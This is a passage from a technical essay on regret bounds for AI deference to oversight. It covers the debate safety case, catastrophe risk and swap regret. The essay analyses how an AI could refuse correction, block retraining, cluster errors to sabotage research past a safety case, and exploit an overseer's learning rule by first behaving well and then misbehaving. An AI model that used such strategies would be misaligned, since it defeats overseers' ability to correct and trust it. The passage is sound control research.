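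His definition of low stakes also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from humans. For most tasks this is a condition on the AI's surroundings, but for deference it nearly assumes the conclusion, because retraining is itself a form of correction. An AI that blocks retraining makes the delay *k* unlimited. The argument can therefore support deference to everyday corrections only if something other than the regret bound ensures that the AI can still be retrained.

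### The debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply Christiano's idea to a slightly superhuman language model that does AI research inside an AI company. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing a system is safe to use in a certain setting. This one, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, focuses on the danger that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking experimental data.

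The developers in this scenario train the model through *debate*. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a model of a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. A full debate would examine every argument and counterargument, which would take far too long, so the debaters follow a single line of argument down to a sub-question that the judge can settle. The rules should make honesty the best strategy for both sides. The safety case then rests on four claims:

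1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so that neither debater could gain much from any other policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

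The first two claims together form an equilibrium claim, which limits errors at the start of deployment. After that, online training keeps the system's incentives the same when its questions change. The claims are about honesty rather than shutdown, but their guarantee is like the one for refusals in the oversight game. It makes dishonest actions rare without ruling them out.

Buhl and colleagues give several reasons for calling this deployment low-stakes. One copy of the model answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another does research in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do one to two weeks of human work. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The model can therefore affect the world only by persuading people, by acting inside the datacentre or through the material it sends out.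 The resets limit how many actions it can coordinate, and retraining removes any misaligned action that debate catches. Buhl and colleagues also expect people to be less systematically biased on these questions because they are technical, and they assume that the model is not extremely superhuman. Before anyone relies on a paper, a checker version of the model debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

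In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give the total regret of such a system as O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*). The second term grows in proportion to *T* because online training uses the same debates as before and can't remove mistakes that those debates fail to penalise. Ignoring constant factors, if *k* is 1 and ε′ is 1%, both terms equal 100ρ at 10,000 rounds. At a million rounds, the first is 1,000ρ and the second is 10,000ρ. The bound on average regret never falls below ρ/100 per round, so this is not a no-regret guarantee in the strict sense.

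Buhl and colleagues support the fourth claim by supposing that sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions, pessimistically treating every error as the most harmful one available, and arguing that the system cannot make *Z* errors in one run. Suppose that a run has 1,000 actions, the average error rate is 1% and *Z* is 20. If errors occur independently, about 1 run in 300 contains 20 or more. But the average is also 1% if half of the runs contain 20 bad actions and the rest contain none, and then sabotage would succeed in half of the runs. An AI that wanted to sabotage research would have reason to group its errors like this. Buhl and colleagues propose to calculate the risk from a probability distribution over the error rate, which would help only if the distribution allows for such grouping.

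They do not think the argument is strong with current techniques. A major gap is that nobody can yet guarantee that the model explores high-reward strategies in training instead of avoiding them. They also note that developers may need evidence that the agent will not tamper with the protocol, for instance by disabling online training, so this argument also takes deference as a premise.

### Raising the cost of a refusal

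Suppose now that every refusal costs *C* and that deferring costs nothing. The payoff range and the payoff gap are then both *C*, which is the most favourable case for the conversion from regret to refusals. By Hartline's bound for Hedge, the expected regret is at most 2*C*√(*T* ln 2). Dividing by the gap gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\le\; \frac{2C\sqrt{T\ln 2}}{C} \;\approx\; 1.67\sqrt{T}.$$

Over 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 166 refusals, whether each one loses $10 or $10 billion. Only the permitted loss changes, from about $1,700 to about $1.7 trillion. Hedge works with payoffs relative to their range, so raising the stakes in every round does not make it refuse less often.

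With the standard learning rate, Hedge would refuse about 84 times in this game, most often at the beginning. It has only about 1 chance in 850 of getting through its first ten rounds without a refusal. The decreasing learning rate that Mourtada and Gaïffas analysed leads to only about 1.1 refusals in total, at any horizon, but the AI still has about a 74% chance of refusing at least once. If one refusal is a catastrophe, that chance is far too high, even though the learner has almost no regret.

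Designers could instead give deferring a much larger starting weight. At a million to one, with the standard learning rate, the chance of any refusal in 10,000 rounds falls to about 1 in 8,000. This safety comes mostly from the designers' prior confidence in deference rather than from learning, and it lasts only while deferring has the higher payoff. If refusing had the higher payoff by the same margin, its weight would catch up after about 1,700 rounds.

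Averaging also makes a fixed loss look smaller as the horizon grows. One refusal that causes a loss of *C* adds *C*/*T* to the average regret over *T* rounds. If *C* equals the AI's normal payoff from 1,000 rounds, the refusal adds a tenth of a normal round's payoff to the average over 10,000 rounds but only a ten-thousandth over 10 million, even though the damage is the same.

No-regret guarantees assume that the payoff range stays fixed as the number of rounds, *T*, grows. A refusal that destroys the value of every later round violates this assumption, because it can lose up to *T* rounds' worth of payoff. With *C* = *T*, the Hedge bound permits a loss of 1.67*T*^1.5. Over 10,000 rounds that is about 1.7 million, although the AI can lose at most 10,000.

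### Sums, products and subconstant regret

Adding up payoffs suits losses that people can make good later. For catastrophes, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply them instead. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to a disaster for society. The payoff μₜ in a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The chance of avoiding it throughout is then the product

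$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T.$$

An AI that runs a 1% risk in each round has an average payoff of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Its chance of getting through 10,000 rounds is 0.99^10,000, or about e^−100, which is effectively zero. To keep the overall risk below 1% over those rounds, the risk per round would have to be at most about one in a million.

A no-regret AI risks catastrophe less and less often, but a regret bound of order √*T* is still not enough. Suppose deferring is safe, each refusal carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and the AI refuses exactly as often as the Hedge bound allows.

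| Horizon | Refusals | Average risk per round | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 0.17% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 167 | 0.017% | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,665 | 0.0017% | 1 in 19 million |

The average risk falls tenfold from each row to the next, as a no-regret guarantee promises, yet catastrophe becomes almost certain.

The √*T* bound is *sublinear*, since total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Plaut and colleagues ask for *subconstant* regret, where the total goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. If total regret is 1/√*T*, for example, it is 0.01 over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million. The overall chance of catastrophe is at most the sum of the chances in each round, so subconstant regret relative to a policy that is always safe makes the overall chance go to zero too.

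Constant regret falls between these. In an earlier example, Hedge with a decreasing learning rate refused about 15.5 times at every horizon. If each refusal carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the AI would have about a 14% chance of causing one. That is much lower than the chances in the table above, but it stays the same however long the AI runs.

Plaut and colleagues also point out that earlier work on multiplying payoffs does not solve the problem, because it bounds the geometric mean (the *T*-th root of the product). Such a bound controls only the average chance of catastrophe. In the example with a 1% risk per round, the geometric mean stays at 0.99 however many rounds there are.

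An AI can run less total risk over a longer period if it knows the horizon in advance and takes more care when there are more rounds to survive. To do this, it needs a safe source of information. An AI that learns only by trying things has none, since any untried action might lead to disaster. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues gets its information by asking a mentor for help.

### Expected regret and unlucky runs

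The Hedge bound limits the AI's average regret over its random choices, so some runs will exceed it, though with full feedback they are unlikely to exceed it by much. *A Drifting-Games Analysis for Online Learning and Applications to Boosting* (2014) gives the standard correction for payoffs between 0 and 1, which is that regret exceeds the ordinary bound by no more than √(*T* ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires the overseer to choose its move without seeing the AI's random choice in the same round. If each refusal loses the whole payoff range, the limit over 10,000 rounds rises from 166 refusals on average to 429 with 99.9% probability, and to 538 if it can fail in only one run in a million.

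The result is much worse for an AI that sees only the payoff of the action it took. The best-known algorithm for this case, Exp3, runs Hedge on estimated losses. It divides each observed loss by the probability of the action that produced it, and records zero for the action it did not take. If the AI defers 1% of the time and loses 0.3 when it does, it records a loss of 30. The estimate is right on average because the AI records zero for deferring in the other 99% of rounds, but rare choices can produce very large estimates.

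Pogodin and Lattimore (2019), in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, describe a bad case that translates directly into oversight. In the first half of the rounds, deferring gives the AI a moderate loss of at most 0.5 per round, and refusing gives no loss. In the second half, deferring gives no loss and refusing gives a loss of 1. Always deferring is the best fixed action. But during the first half, the AI defers less and less often, and each time it does defer, its estimate of the loss from deferring grows by a larger amount. By the halfway point, that estimate may be so large that the AI never defers again. Over 10,000 rounds, it would then refuse 5,000 times in a row while refusing gives the larger loss.

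Pogodin and Lattimore prove that, for long horizons, the regret in such an example is at least a quarter of the number of rounds with a probability that does not shrink as the horizon grows. Expected regret can still stay small because other runs offset the runs with high regret. In some of these other runs, the AI refuses while refusing is profitable, switches to deferring in time, and earns more than it would have by always deferring. An overseer who runs one AI once gets only one of these outcomes.

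The example depends on a long stretch in which refusing has the higher payoff, so it does not arise if deferring has the higher payoff in every round. It applies to an overseer who is careless at first and attentive later.

Small changes to the algorithm remove the problem. *Explore no more* (2015) adds a small constant to the probability by which Exp3 divides, so that a rare choice can no longer produce an extreme estimate. Exp3.P, an older variant, adds a bonus to its estimates instead. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) restates its guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, and payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret for *K* actions is at most

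$$\sqrt{\frac{TK}{\ln K}}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 5.15\sqrt{TK\ln K}.$$

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this limits regret to about 1,780 with 99.9% probability. If each refusal loses the whole payoff range, the AI can refuse in up to about 18% of rounds, compared with 4% under full feedback. If each refusal loses only 0.2 of that range, the limit rises to about 8,900 refusals, or 89% of rounds.

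Rare bad runs also occur when payoffs are random but their averages stay the same. For such problems, the lowest achievable expected regret grows in proportion to ln *T*, and several algorithms reach it. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) prove that with these algorithms, the chance that regret exceeds *x* is roughly 1/*x*, for *x* up to a fixed fraction of the horizon. The result requires a condition that holds for most continuous payoff distributions in the families the paper covers. Over 10,000 rounds, the AI then has very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the worse action in a large share of them.

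This risk is hard to see in the average because a loss of order *T* that occurs with probability of order 1/*T* adds only a constant to expected regret, less than the ln *T* that the algorithm loses anyway. It would show up in the average of the squared losses, where the same event adds a term of order *T*.

Fan and Glynn also identify the most likely cause. The better action happens to do badly the first few times the learner tries it, and the learner then tries it so rarely that it takes a very long time to discover its mistake. Similarly, if an overseer's first few corrections are unhelpful, an AI might conclude that deferring has a low reward and refuse correction for most of its deployment.

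More exploration makes a disastrous run less likely. For the algorithms that Fan and Glynn modify, doubling the exploration changes the tail from about 1/*x* to about 1/*x*². But when deferring is the better action, the extra exploration consists of refusals, so the AI would refuse about twice as often in an ordinary run. This trade is reasonable if the danger lies in a long series of refusals, but bad if a single refusal is enough to cause the harm.

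These algorithms also depend on assumptions about how noisy the payoffs are. If the better action's payoffs vary more than the designers assumed, expected regret can grow as a power of *T* with an exponent close to 1, so average regret per round hardly falls.

The 1/*x* tail is not universal. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) shows that two broad classes of payoffs, including bounded ones, do not meet the general condition that forces it. For payoffs with finitely many possible values, the paper also works out exactly how fast the tail falls. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) designs policies that keep expected regret low and make large regret much rarer. Such results address the objection that an average over runs can hide a terrible run, but not the objection about single refusals, because a limit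 of 429 does not rule out a single refusal, even if the limit almost never fails.

### Lowering the stakes by design

Engineers can try to make a bound on the average sufficient by reducing the harm that one decision can do. Suppose a company can bear a total loss of $1 million over a million decisions. At the Hedge limit of 1,665 refusals, it can afford to lose about $600 per refusal. With a $600 spending cap on each decision, the regret bound would limit the total loss from refusals to about $1 million, provided money is the only thing at risk and the AI cannot get around the cap.

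Faster retraining also helps. Under Christiano's target, cutting the delay to a tenth cuts the permitted loss to a tenth. With the rotation of learners described above, the same change cuts the loss to about a third. In both cases, faster retraining does not reduce the harm from a decision that takes effect before anyone can respond.

The protection the bound gives also depends on what counts as one decision, which Buhl and colleagues list as an open question for their datacentre. If developers give feedback on each of a run's 1,000 actions, the bound is of order ρ√*T*. If they judge only the finished run, there are a thousandth as many decisions, but each can do up to 1,000 times as much harm, so the bound is about 32 times larger for the same work. Restricting what the agent can do in each step therefore achieves little if nobody checks the steps.

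Buhl and colleagues accept that their low-stakes claim will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Their third and fourth claims then fail too, because developers can no longer wait for errors to occur and then train them away. They still consider the argument useful because early systems under careful conditions might be low-stakes and could do research that makes later systems safer. They also suggest two ways to extend the argument.

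One is to apply something like online training to candidate actions before the AI carries any of them out. The possible gain can be estimated by assuming that the AI produces *m* candidates for each step, learns from feedback on all of them, and then carries out one at random. Over *T* steps it learns from *mT* candidates, of which at most 1.67√(*mT*) are refusals on average. Only one in *m* takes effect, so the expected number of actual refusals is at most 1.67√(*T*/*m*). With 100 candidates per step, the bound over 10,000 steps falls from 166 to 17. Bringing it below one would take about 28,000 candidates per step. This assumes that the overseer can judge an action without seeing its results, and that the AI behaves the same whether or not an action will take effect. Mistakes that the overseer can't recognise would continue at the same rate. Buhl and colleagues expect the method to repair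 the third claim at best, and the fourth only in part.

They also suggest reusing the evidence for the first two claims. A method developed to check the model's training by finding situations where it behaves badly might also produce training data that closely resembles deployment, leaving fewer surprises. They add that a proof of a low error rate should in practice raise confidence that the system is not badly misaligned, and that people may be less likely to miss more serious errors. They say they are far from confident in these ideas. The last one is also doubtful for an AI that chooses its errors, since it would look for serious harms that people fail to notice.

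Christiano warns that the result can be a disaster even if no single decision matters much. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. Its institutions could still decay gradually if people did not understand what each step did. Faster retraining would not prevent this, because the feedback itself would be wrong.

Suppose each refusal removes 0.01% of the overseer's remaining ability to correct the AI. If the AI's payoff fully reflects this loss and favours deferring, the Hedge bound allows about 166 refusals in 10,000 rounds, and the overseer keeps 98% of that ability. If the payoff omits the loss because it is too small for anyone to notice, and refusing gets the job done faster, the AI may learn to refuse in nearly every round, leaving the overseer with about 37%. The regret bound holds in both cases because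 it limits only the losses that the payoff records.

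## Swap regret as protection against manipulation

A learner can have low external regret and still repeat the same serious mistake in every round, as the AI did in the two-channel game described earlier. *Swap regret* is a stricter measure that counts such mistakes. It also matters when the overseer is the learner, because a strategic AI can exploit an overseer with low external regret but high swap regret.

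### Replacing one action with another

Swap regret is the most a learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions, wherever it played that action, with another of its choice. If φ is a rule that names a replacement for every action, then

$$SR_T = \max_{\varphi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_t(\varphi(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\big].$$

External regret considers only the rules that replace every action with the same one, so it is never larger than swap regret. Four rounds of the two-channel game illustrate the difference.

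| Round | Overseer's channel | AI's action | AI's payoff | Payoff if it always defers on channel 1 | Payoff if it swaps each refusal for deferring on the same channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | refuse on 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | refuse on 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | refuse on 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | refuse on 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 8/3 | 2 | 4 |

The AI's external regret is 2 − 8/3 = −2/3, while its swap regret is 4 − 8/3 = 4/3. The swap regret is 1/3 per round, the amount the AI loses each time it refuses.

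Using swap regret makes the conversion from regret to refusals work in more games. Each way of refusing needs only its own deferring counterpart that beats it by at least *D* in every round, rather than one deferring action that beats every refusal. Replacing every refusal with its counterpart would gain at least *D* each time, so the expected number of refusals is at most the expected swap regret divided by *D*.

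Low swap regret also leads to a *correlated equilibrium*, which is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a player has no reason to deviate even after hearing the mediator's recommendation, which may contain information about what the other player will do. Hartline shows that the record of play is a correlated equilibrium if and only if neither player has positive swap regret. The argument is the same as for coarse correlated equilibrium, with swaps in place of fixed actions.

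A version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6 shows how the two notions differ. If the players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, each averages 0. No fixed action would have averaged more, since rock would have averaged 0, scissors −2.5 and paper −3.5. But a player who is told to play paper can infer that the other will play scissors, and would gain 2 by playing rock instead. This happens in half the rounds, so each player has a swap regret of 1 per round, and their record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

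### The Blum–Mansour construction

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to build a learner with low swap regret out of learners with low external regret. In Hartline's presentation, the learner runs one copy of a rule such as Hedge for each of its *k* actions. The copy for an action has the job of finding a better alternative for the rounds in which the learner plays that action. Each round has four steps:

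1. Every copy outputs a probability for each action.
2. The learner computes probabilities *p* that are consistent with these outputs. If it picked a copy according to *p* and then drew an action from that copy's output, its chance of playing each action would again be *p*.
3. The learner draws its action from *p*.
4. It reports the payoffs of all actions to every copy, multiplied by the probability *p* of that copy's own action.

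Suppose an AI can defer or refuse. The copy for deferring outputs a 90% chance of deferring, and the copy for refusing outputs a 30% chance. The consistent probability of deferring is then 75%, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The copy for deferring receives three quarters of each payoff, and the copy for refusing receives one quarter. Consistent probabilities always exist because they are the stationary distribution of a Markov chain.

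The proof adds up the copies' guarantees. The copy for action *a* earns nearly as much on its share of the payoffs as it would by always choosing the replacement φ(*a*). Together, the replacements earn exactly what the learner would have earned under the swap rule φ. By step 2, the copies' own choices together earn what the learner actually earned. The learner's swap regret is therefore at most *k* times the regret bound of one copy.

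With Hedge and a payoff range of *h*, the total is at most 2*kh*√(*T* ln *k*). Hartline notes that using copies that don't need to know the horizon in advance can reduce this bound to 2*h*√(*kT* ln *k*). In the two-channel game, the smaller bound limits the AI to about 1,884 refusals in 10,000 rounds, or 19%, whereas an external-regret bound alone gave no limit. Over a million rounds, the limit falls to 1.9%.

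A player also gets low swap regret by choosing its best response to *calibrated* forecasts, an earlier result restated in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026). Forecasts of refusal are calibrated if the AI refuses as often as forecast, for example in 30% of the rounds for which the forecast was 30%.

### Exploiting an overseer who relies on the record

Swap regret matters most when the other player, called the leader or the optimizer, knows how the learner learns and plans around it. As explained in the conversion section, a leader facing any no-regret learner can secure nearly its Stackelberg value, which is the highest average payoff it could get by announcing a strategy in advance. The announced strategy may be random, and the value assumes that the other player breaks ties in the leader's favour. A learner is *manipulable* if, in some game, a leader can beat its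 Stackelberg value by an amount per round that does not shrink as the horizon grows.

Hedge and every other *mean-based* rule can be manipulated. A rule is mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best total. Deng and colleagues use a definition in which an action that trails the best by more than γ*T* is played with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as the horizon *T* grows. Some variants of Exp3 are also mean-based.

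Hartline works through a three-action game, adapted from Deng and colleagues, in which the leader exploits such a learner. Suppose the leader is an AI and the learner is an overseer whose trust depends on the AI's past record. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Overseer relies on the AI (Left) | Overseer investigates (Mid) | Overseer ignores the AI (Right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaves well (Up) | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
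| AI misbehaves (Down) | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

These payoffs fit oversight only loosely, as they weren't designed to describe it. The overseer benefits a little from relying on a well-behaved AI, benefits from investigating only if the AI is misbehaving, and always gets 0 from ignoring the AI. The AI gains only by misbehaving while the overseer ignores it.

The AI's Stackelberg value in this game is zero. If it announces that it will behave well less than 50% of the time, the overseer investigates and the AI gets −2. Between 50% and about 91%, the overseer ignores it, and the AI averages 0 at exactly 50% and less than 0 at higher rates. Above about 91%, the overseer relies on it and the AI gets 0.

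Suppose the AI behaves well for 500 rounds and misbehaves for the next 500, while the overseer always chooses the action that would have earned the overseer the most in total so far. The table shows these totals for each action.

| Rounds played | Rely | Investigate | Ignore | What the overseer does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Keeps relying on the AI |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Starts to ignore the AI |
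| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

The AI earns nothing for 550 rounds and then 2 in each of the last 450, for a total of about 900. The overseer stops relying on the AI after 50 rounds of misbehaviour. But it never investigates, because the 500 early rounds in which an investigation would have been wasted still count against investigating.

The overseer's total is 0, and the best fixed action would also have earned 0, so the overseer has no external regret. Its swap regret is 450, because it ignored the AI in the last 450 rounds and would have gained 1 more in each by investigating.

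Hedge shifts its probabilities gradually, so the trick gains the AI less over short horizons. With the standard learning rate, the AI earns about 0.26 per round over 1,000 rounds and about 0.8 per round over 100,000, close to the 0.9 it gets from the overseer in the table. Deng and colleagues show that the same kind of two-phase plan works against any mean-based learner, so the AI doesn't need to know exactly which rule the overseer follows.

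Hartline credits the first example of such manipulation to Mark Braverman and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that a seller in an auction could take the entire surplus from a buyer who bids with a mean-based rule. The leader's best sequence of moves against a given learner may be difficult to compute, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) gives hardness results for this problem. But this difficulty does little to protect the learner when the leader can manipulate it by behaving well at first and then badly.

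### Why low swap regret prevents this

An overseer with low swap regret effectively keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it ignored the AI. Soon after the overseer starts ignoring a misbehaving AI, this record shows that investigating would have done better. The 500 earlier rounds barely affect the record because the overseer was relying on the AI then.

Hartline's general proof sorts the rounds by what the learner did. Take all rounds in which it played action *b*, and let ρ_b be the average amount it could have gained in them by switching to the best alternative. The leader's moves in those rounds amount to a mixed strategy against which *b* is within ρ_b of a best response. If ρ_b were zero, the leader could average at most the Stackelberg value *V* in those rounds. A small ρ_b allows slightly more. The leader's highest payoff is the solution of a linear program in which ρ_b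 appears in one constraint, so it is at most *V* + *C*ρ_b for some constant *C* that depends only on the game. Averaging over the learner's actions gives

$$\text{leader's average payoff} \;\le\; V + C\,r,$$

where *r* is the learner's swap regret per round. As *r* goes to zero, the leader's advantage disappears.

External regret can't replace swap regret in this argument, because gains in one group of rounds can offset losses in another. Compared with always investigating, the overseer in the example gained 450 in rounds when it relied on the AI and lost 450 in rounds when it ignored the AI.

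In that game *C* is 2, and the overseer's swap regret is 0.45 per round, so the AI can average at most 0.9, which is exactly what it earned. If the overseer used the Blum–Mansour construction instead, the lower of the two bounds would limit the AI to 0.46 per round over 1,000 rounds and to 0.015 over a million, so strong protection would take many rounds.

It can be much slower. In another of Hartline's examples, each player has two actions. The leader gets 1 if it plays Up while the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets a small payoff, say 0.001, if it plays Right while the leader plays Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is zero, because any announced chance of Up makes Right the learner's best response. But when the learner plays Left against Up, it loses only 0.001 while the leader gains 1. *C* is therefore 1,000, and a smaller learner payoff would make *C* larger.

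Suppose an overseer in this position runs Hedge with a learning rate suited to payoffs between 0 and 1. An AI that always plays Up then earns about 0.4 per round over a million rounds, even though the overseer's regret is 0.0004 per round. An overseer who is almost indifferent between two responses learns very slowly which one is better, however much the difference matters to the AI.

### Low swap regret is also necessary

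In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), Mansour, Mohri and colleagues prove the converse. If a learning rule has swap regret *R* on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a leader playing against it can earn a total of *R*/2 more than the Stackelberg value.

Their construction turns the bad sequence into a game. The leader has one action for each round of the sequence, which gives the learner that round's payoffs. The leader's payoff is half of what the learner would gain by making the best swap. A leader that plays its actions in order recreates the bad sequence and collects *R*/2. But it can't profit by announcing a strategy, because a learner that chooses its best response has nothing to gain from any swap. A final step reduces the number of leader actions from one per round to 2^*N*, where *N* is the number of learner actions.

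The game with the investigating overseer nearly follows this recipe. The AI's payoffs are twice the overseer's gain from investigating instead of ignoring, except when the overseer investigates.

In these games the leader profits directly from the learner's mistakes, but a real AI might want something else. An overseer who knew exactly what it wanted could perhaps use a weaker rule, but overseers rarely know this. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, study a learner that knows its own payoffs but has only a probability distribution over the leader's. They build on their earlier result that all no-swap-regret rules leave the leader the same set of long-run outcomes to choose from, and that every no-regret rule leaves it at least that set.

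They then show how to compute the learner's best no-regret rule efficiently. Under this rule, the learner offers each possible type of leader a particular outcome and switches to a no-swap-regret rule if the leader deviates from it. The same earlier work found games in which Hedge is a poor choice whatever the distribution, because another rule does at least as well against every leader and better against some.

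### Private information and several moves

An overseer often knows things the AI doesn't, such as what an incident report contains. Game theorists call a game with this kind of private information a *Bayesian game*. Mansour and colleagues give one in which a leader beats the natural approach by an amount proportional to *T*, where the natural approach is to run a separate no-swap-regret learner for each situation the overseer might be in.

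Part of the difficulty is that the same behaviour can be described in several ways. An overseer that monitors each of two systems with probability one half might toss one coin to decide whether to monitor both or neither, or it might always monitor exactly one, chosen at random with equal probability. A rule that replaces "monitor both" with something else changes what the overseer does in the first case but not in the second, so the overseer's swap regret depends on the description.

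Mansour and colleagues propose two measures. *Polytope swap regret* uses whichever description leaves the learner with the least regret, and keeping it low is enough to prevent manipulation. *Linear swap regret* allows only replacements that are linear functions of the learner's probabilities, and keeping it low is necessary to prevent manipulation but not enough.

In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) found a necessary and sufficient condition for protection against manipulation in Bayesian games and *extensive-form games*. In extensive-form games, players make several moves in sequence, as they would if an AI could respond to a correction before it took effect. The condition is based on a measure called *profile swap regret*. It is calculated by dividing the average record of play into parts in which each player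 uses a fixed strategy, then adding up what the learner could gain by switching to its best response in each part. Profile swap regret is the smallest sum that any such division gives.

They also give efficient learning rules for which this regret grows only as √*T*. However, computing the regret from a record of play is NP-hard, which is a problem for anyone who wants to audit a learner. The condition assumes the learner can see the leader's actions. If the learner sees only what each of its own actions would have earned, the exact requirement is low polytope swap regret.

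### Several overseers and limited budgets

When an AI answers to more than one overseer, protecting each of them separately does not protect them jointly. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two learners that both use the Blum–Mansour construction. In oversight terms, the AI works on one of two systems in each round, and each overseer inspects one system, hoping to pick the one the AI is working on. The AI's payoff is 1 if the overseers inspect different systems and 0 if they inspect the same one.

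If the AI alternates between the systems, both overseers choose almost at random, and they choose different systems in about half of the rounds. If it follows any fixed strategy, even a fair coin, its choices by chance favour one system for a while and draw both overseers toward it. With a fair coin, the overseers choose different systems in roughly 48.5% of rounds. The AI's advantage from alternating is small, but it does not vanish as the horizon grows, even though each overseer has low swap regret.

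Collina and colleagues also construct rules that protect the learners jointly while keeping each one's swap regret low. These rules have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no set of rules that runs in polynomial time can give this protection in every game. Overseers who can share secret random numbers avoid the problem, because they can act as a single learner.

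Limited resources are harder to deal with. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, a learner whose actions draw on a fixed budget can't guarantee low external regret against every opponent, let alone low swap regret. It has to choose between spending now and saving for a later round that may matter more. An overseer with a fixed number of inspections has the same problem.

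### What this adds for deference

If the AI has only two actions, deferring and refusing, a guarantee of low swap regret adds nothing to one of low external regret. Deng and colleagues prove that low external regret implies low swap regret for any learner with two actions. There are only three swaps: always defer, always refuse, or exchange the two. External regret bounds the gain from each of the first two, and the gain from the exchange is their sum. The limit on refusals therefore stays the same. In the monitoring game from the first section, the AI still refuses in a quarter of rounds when both learners have no swap regret.

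The same result protects an overseer who can only monitor or trust. In the long run, the AI cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value by using an old record to keep such an overseer's guard down, as it did in the three-action game.

However, an AI that earns no more than its Stackelberg value may still refuse often. In the monitoring game, suppose the AI commits to refusing slightly more than a quarter of the time. The overseer's best response is to monitor every round, so the AI earns approval whenever it defers, for an average payoff of almost 0.75. This is the most it can get by announcing a strategy, compared with 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium. An overseer with no swap regret prevents the AI from earning more than this, but doesn't prevent the refusals.

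Swap regret helps most when the AI itself is the learner with low swap regret and has many ways to defer and refuse. The AI then can't offset the losses from refusing with gains from choosing the right channel or the right task. But the bound covers only a total over many rounds, so it doesn't rule out a single disastrous refusal. It also treats the overseer's moves as fixed, although the overseer might have acted differently if the AI had.

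## Overseers who react to past refusals, and damage that cannot be undone

To calculate external or swap regret, one changes the AI's actions and holds the overseer's moves fixed. This is reasonable for an *oblivious* overseer, who fixes every move before the first round, for example by setting an inspection schedule and keeping to it. An *adaptive* overseer chooses each move based on what the AI has done so far, and may respond to a refusal by inspecting more often or removing some of the AI's permissions.

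Hedge's regret bound still holds against an adaptive overseer who can't see the AI's random choice in the current round. But the bound no longer compares the AI's loss with the loss it would have had by acting differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the comparison replaces the player's actions with others but keeps the adversary's reactions to the original ones.

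### A restriction that never ends

Suppose an overseer trusts the AI until its first refusal and then restricts it for good. The AI's payoffs are as follows.

| | No refusal so far | After the first refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AI defers | 1 | 0.2 |
| AI refuses | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Over 1,000 rounds, an AI that always refuses gets 1.1 once and 0.3 in each of the other 999, for a total of 300.8. An AI that always defers gets 1,000, about 699 more. Yet the AI that always refuses has lower external regret.

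| | Total payoff | Best fixed action against the same overseer moves | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 300.8 | 300.8, by refusing | 0 |
| Always defers | 1,000 | 1,100, by refusing | 100 |

In the first row's comparison, the restriction stays in place even for an AI that never refused. In the second row's, the AI can refuse 1,000 times without any response. Refusing yields 0.1 more than deferring in every round, whether or not the restriction is in force, so external regret is 0.1 times the number of deferrals. An AI with no external regret must therefore refuse in nearly every round.

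Hedge, with its standard learning rate, has a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through the first ten rounds without a refusal, and earns about 280 in total. The overseer's threat doesn't affect Hedge, because the payoff gap compares deferring with refusing within a single round and the punishment comes later. Counting the whole later loss in the round of the refusal would again make the payoff range grow with the horizon. Swap regret doesn't help either, since it is also zero for an AI that always refuses.

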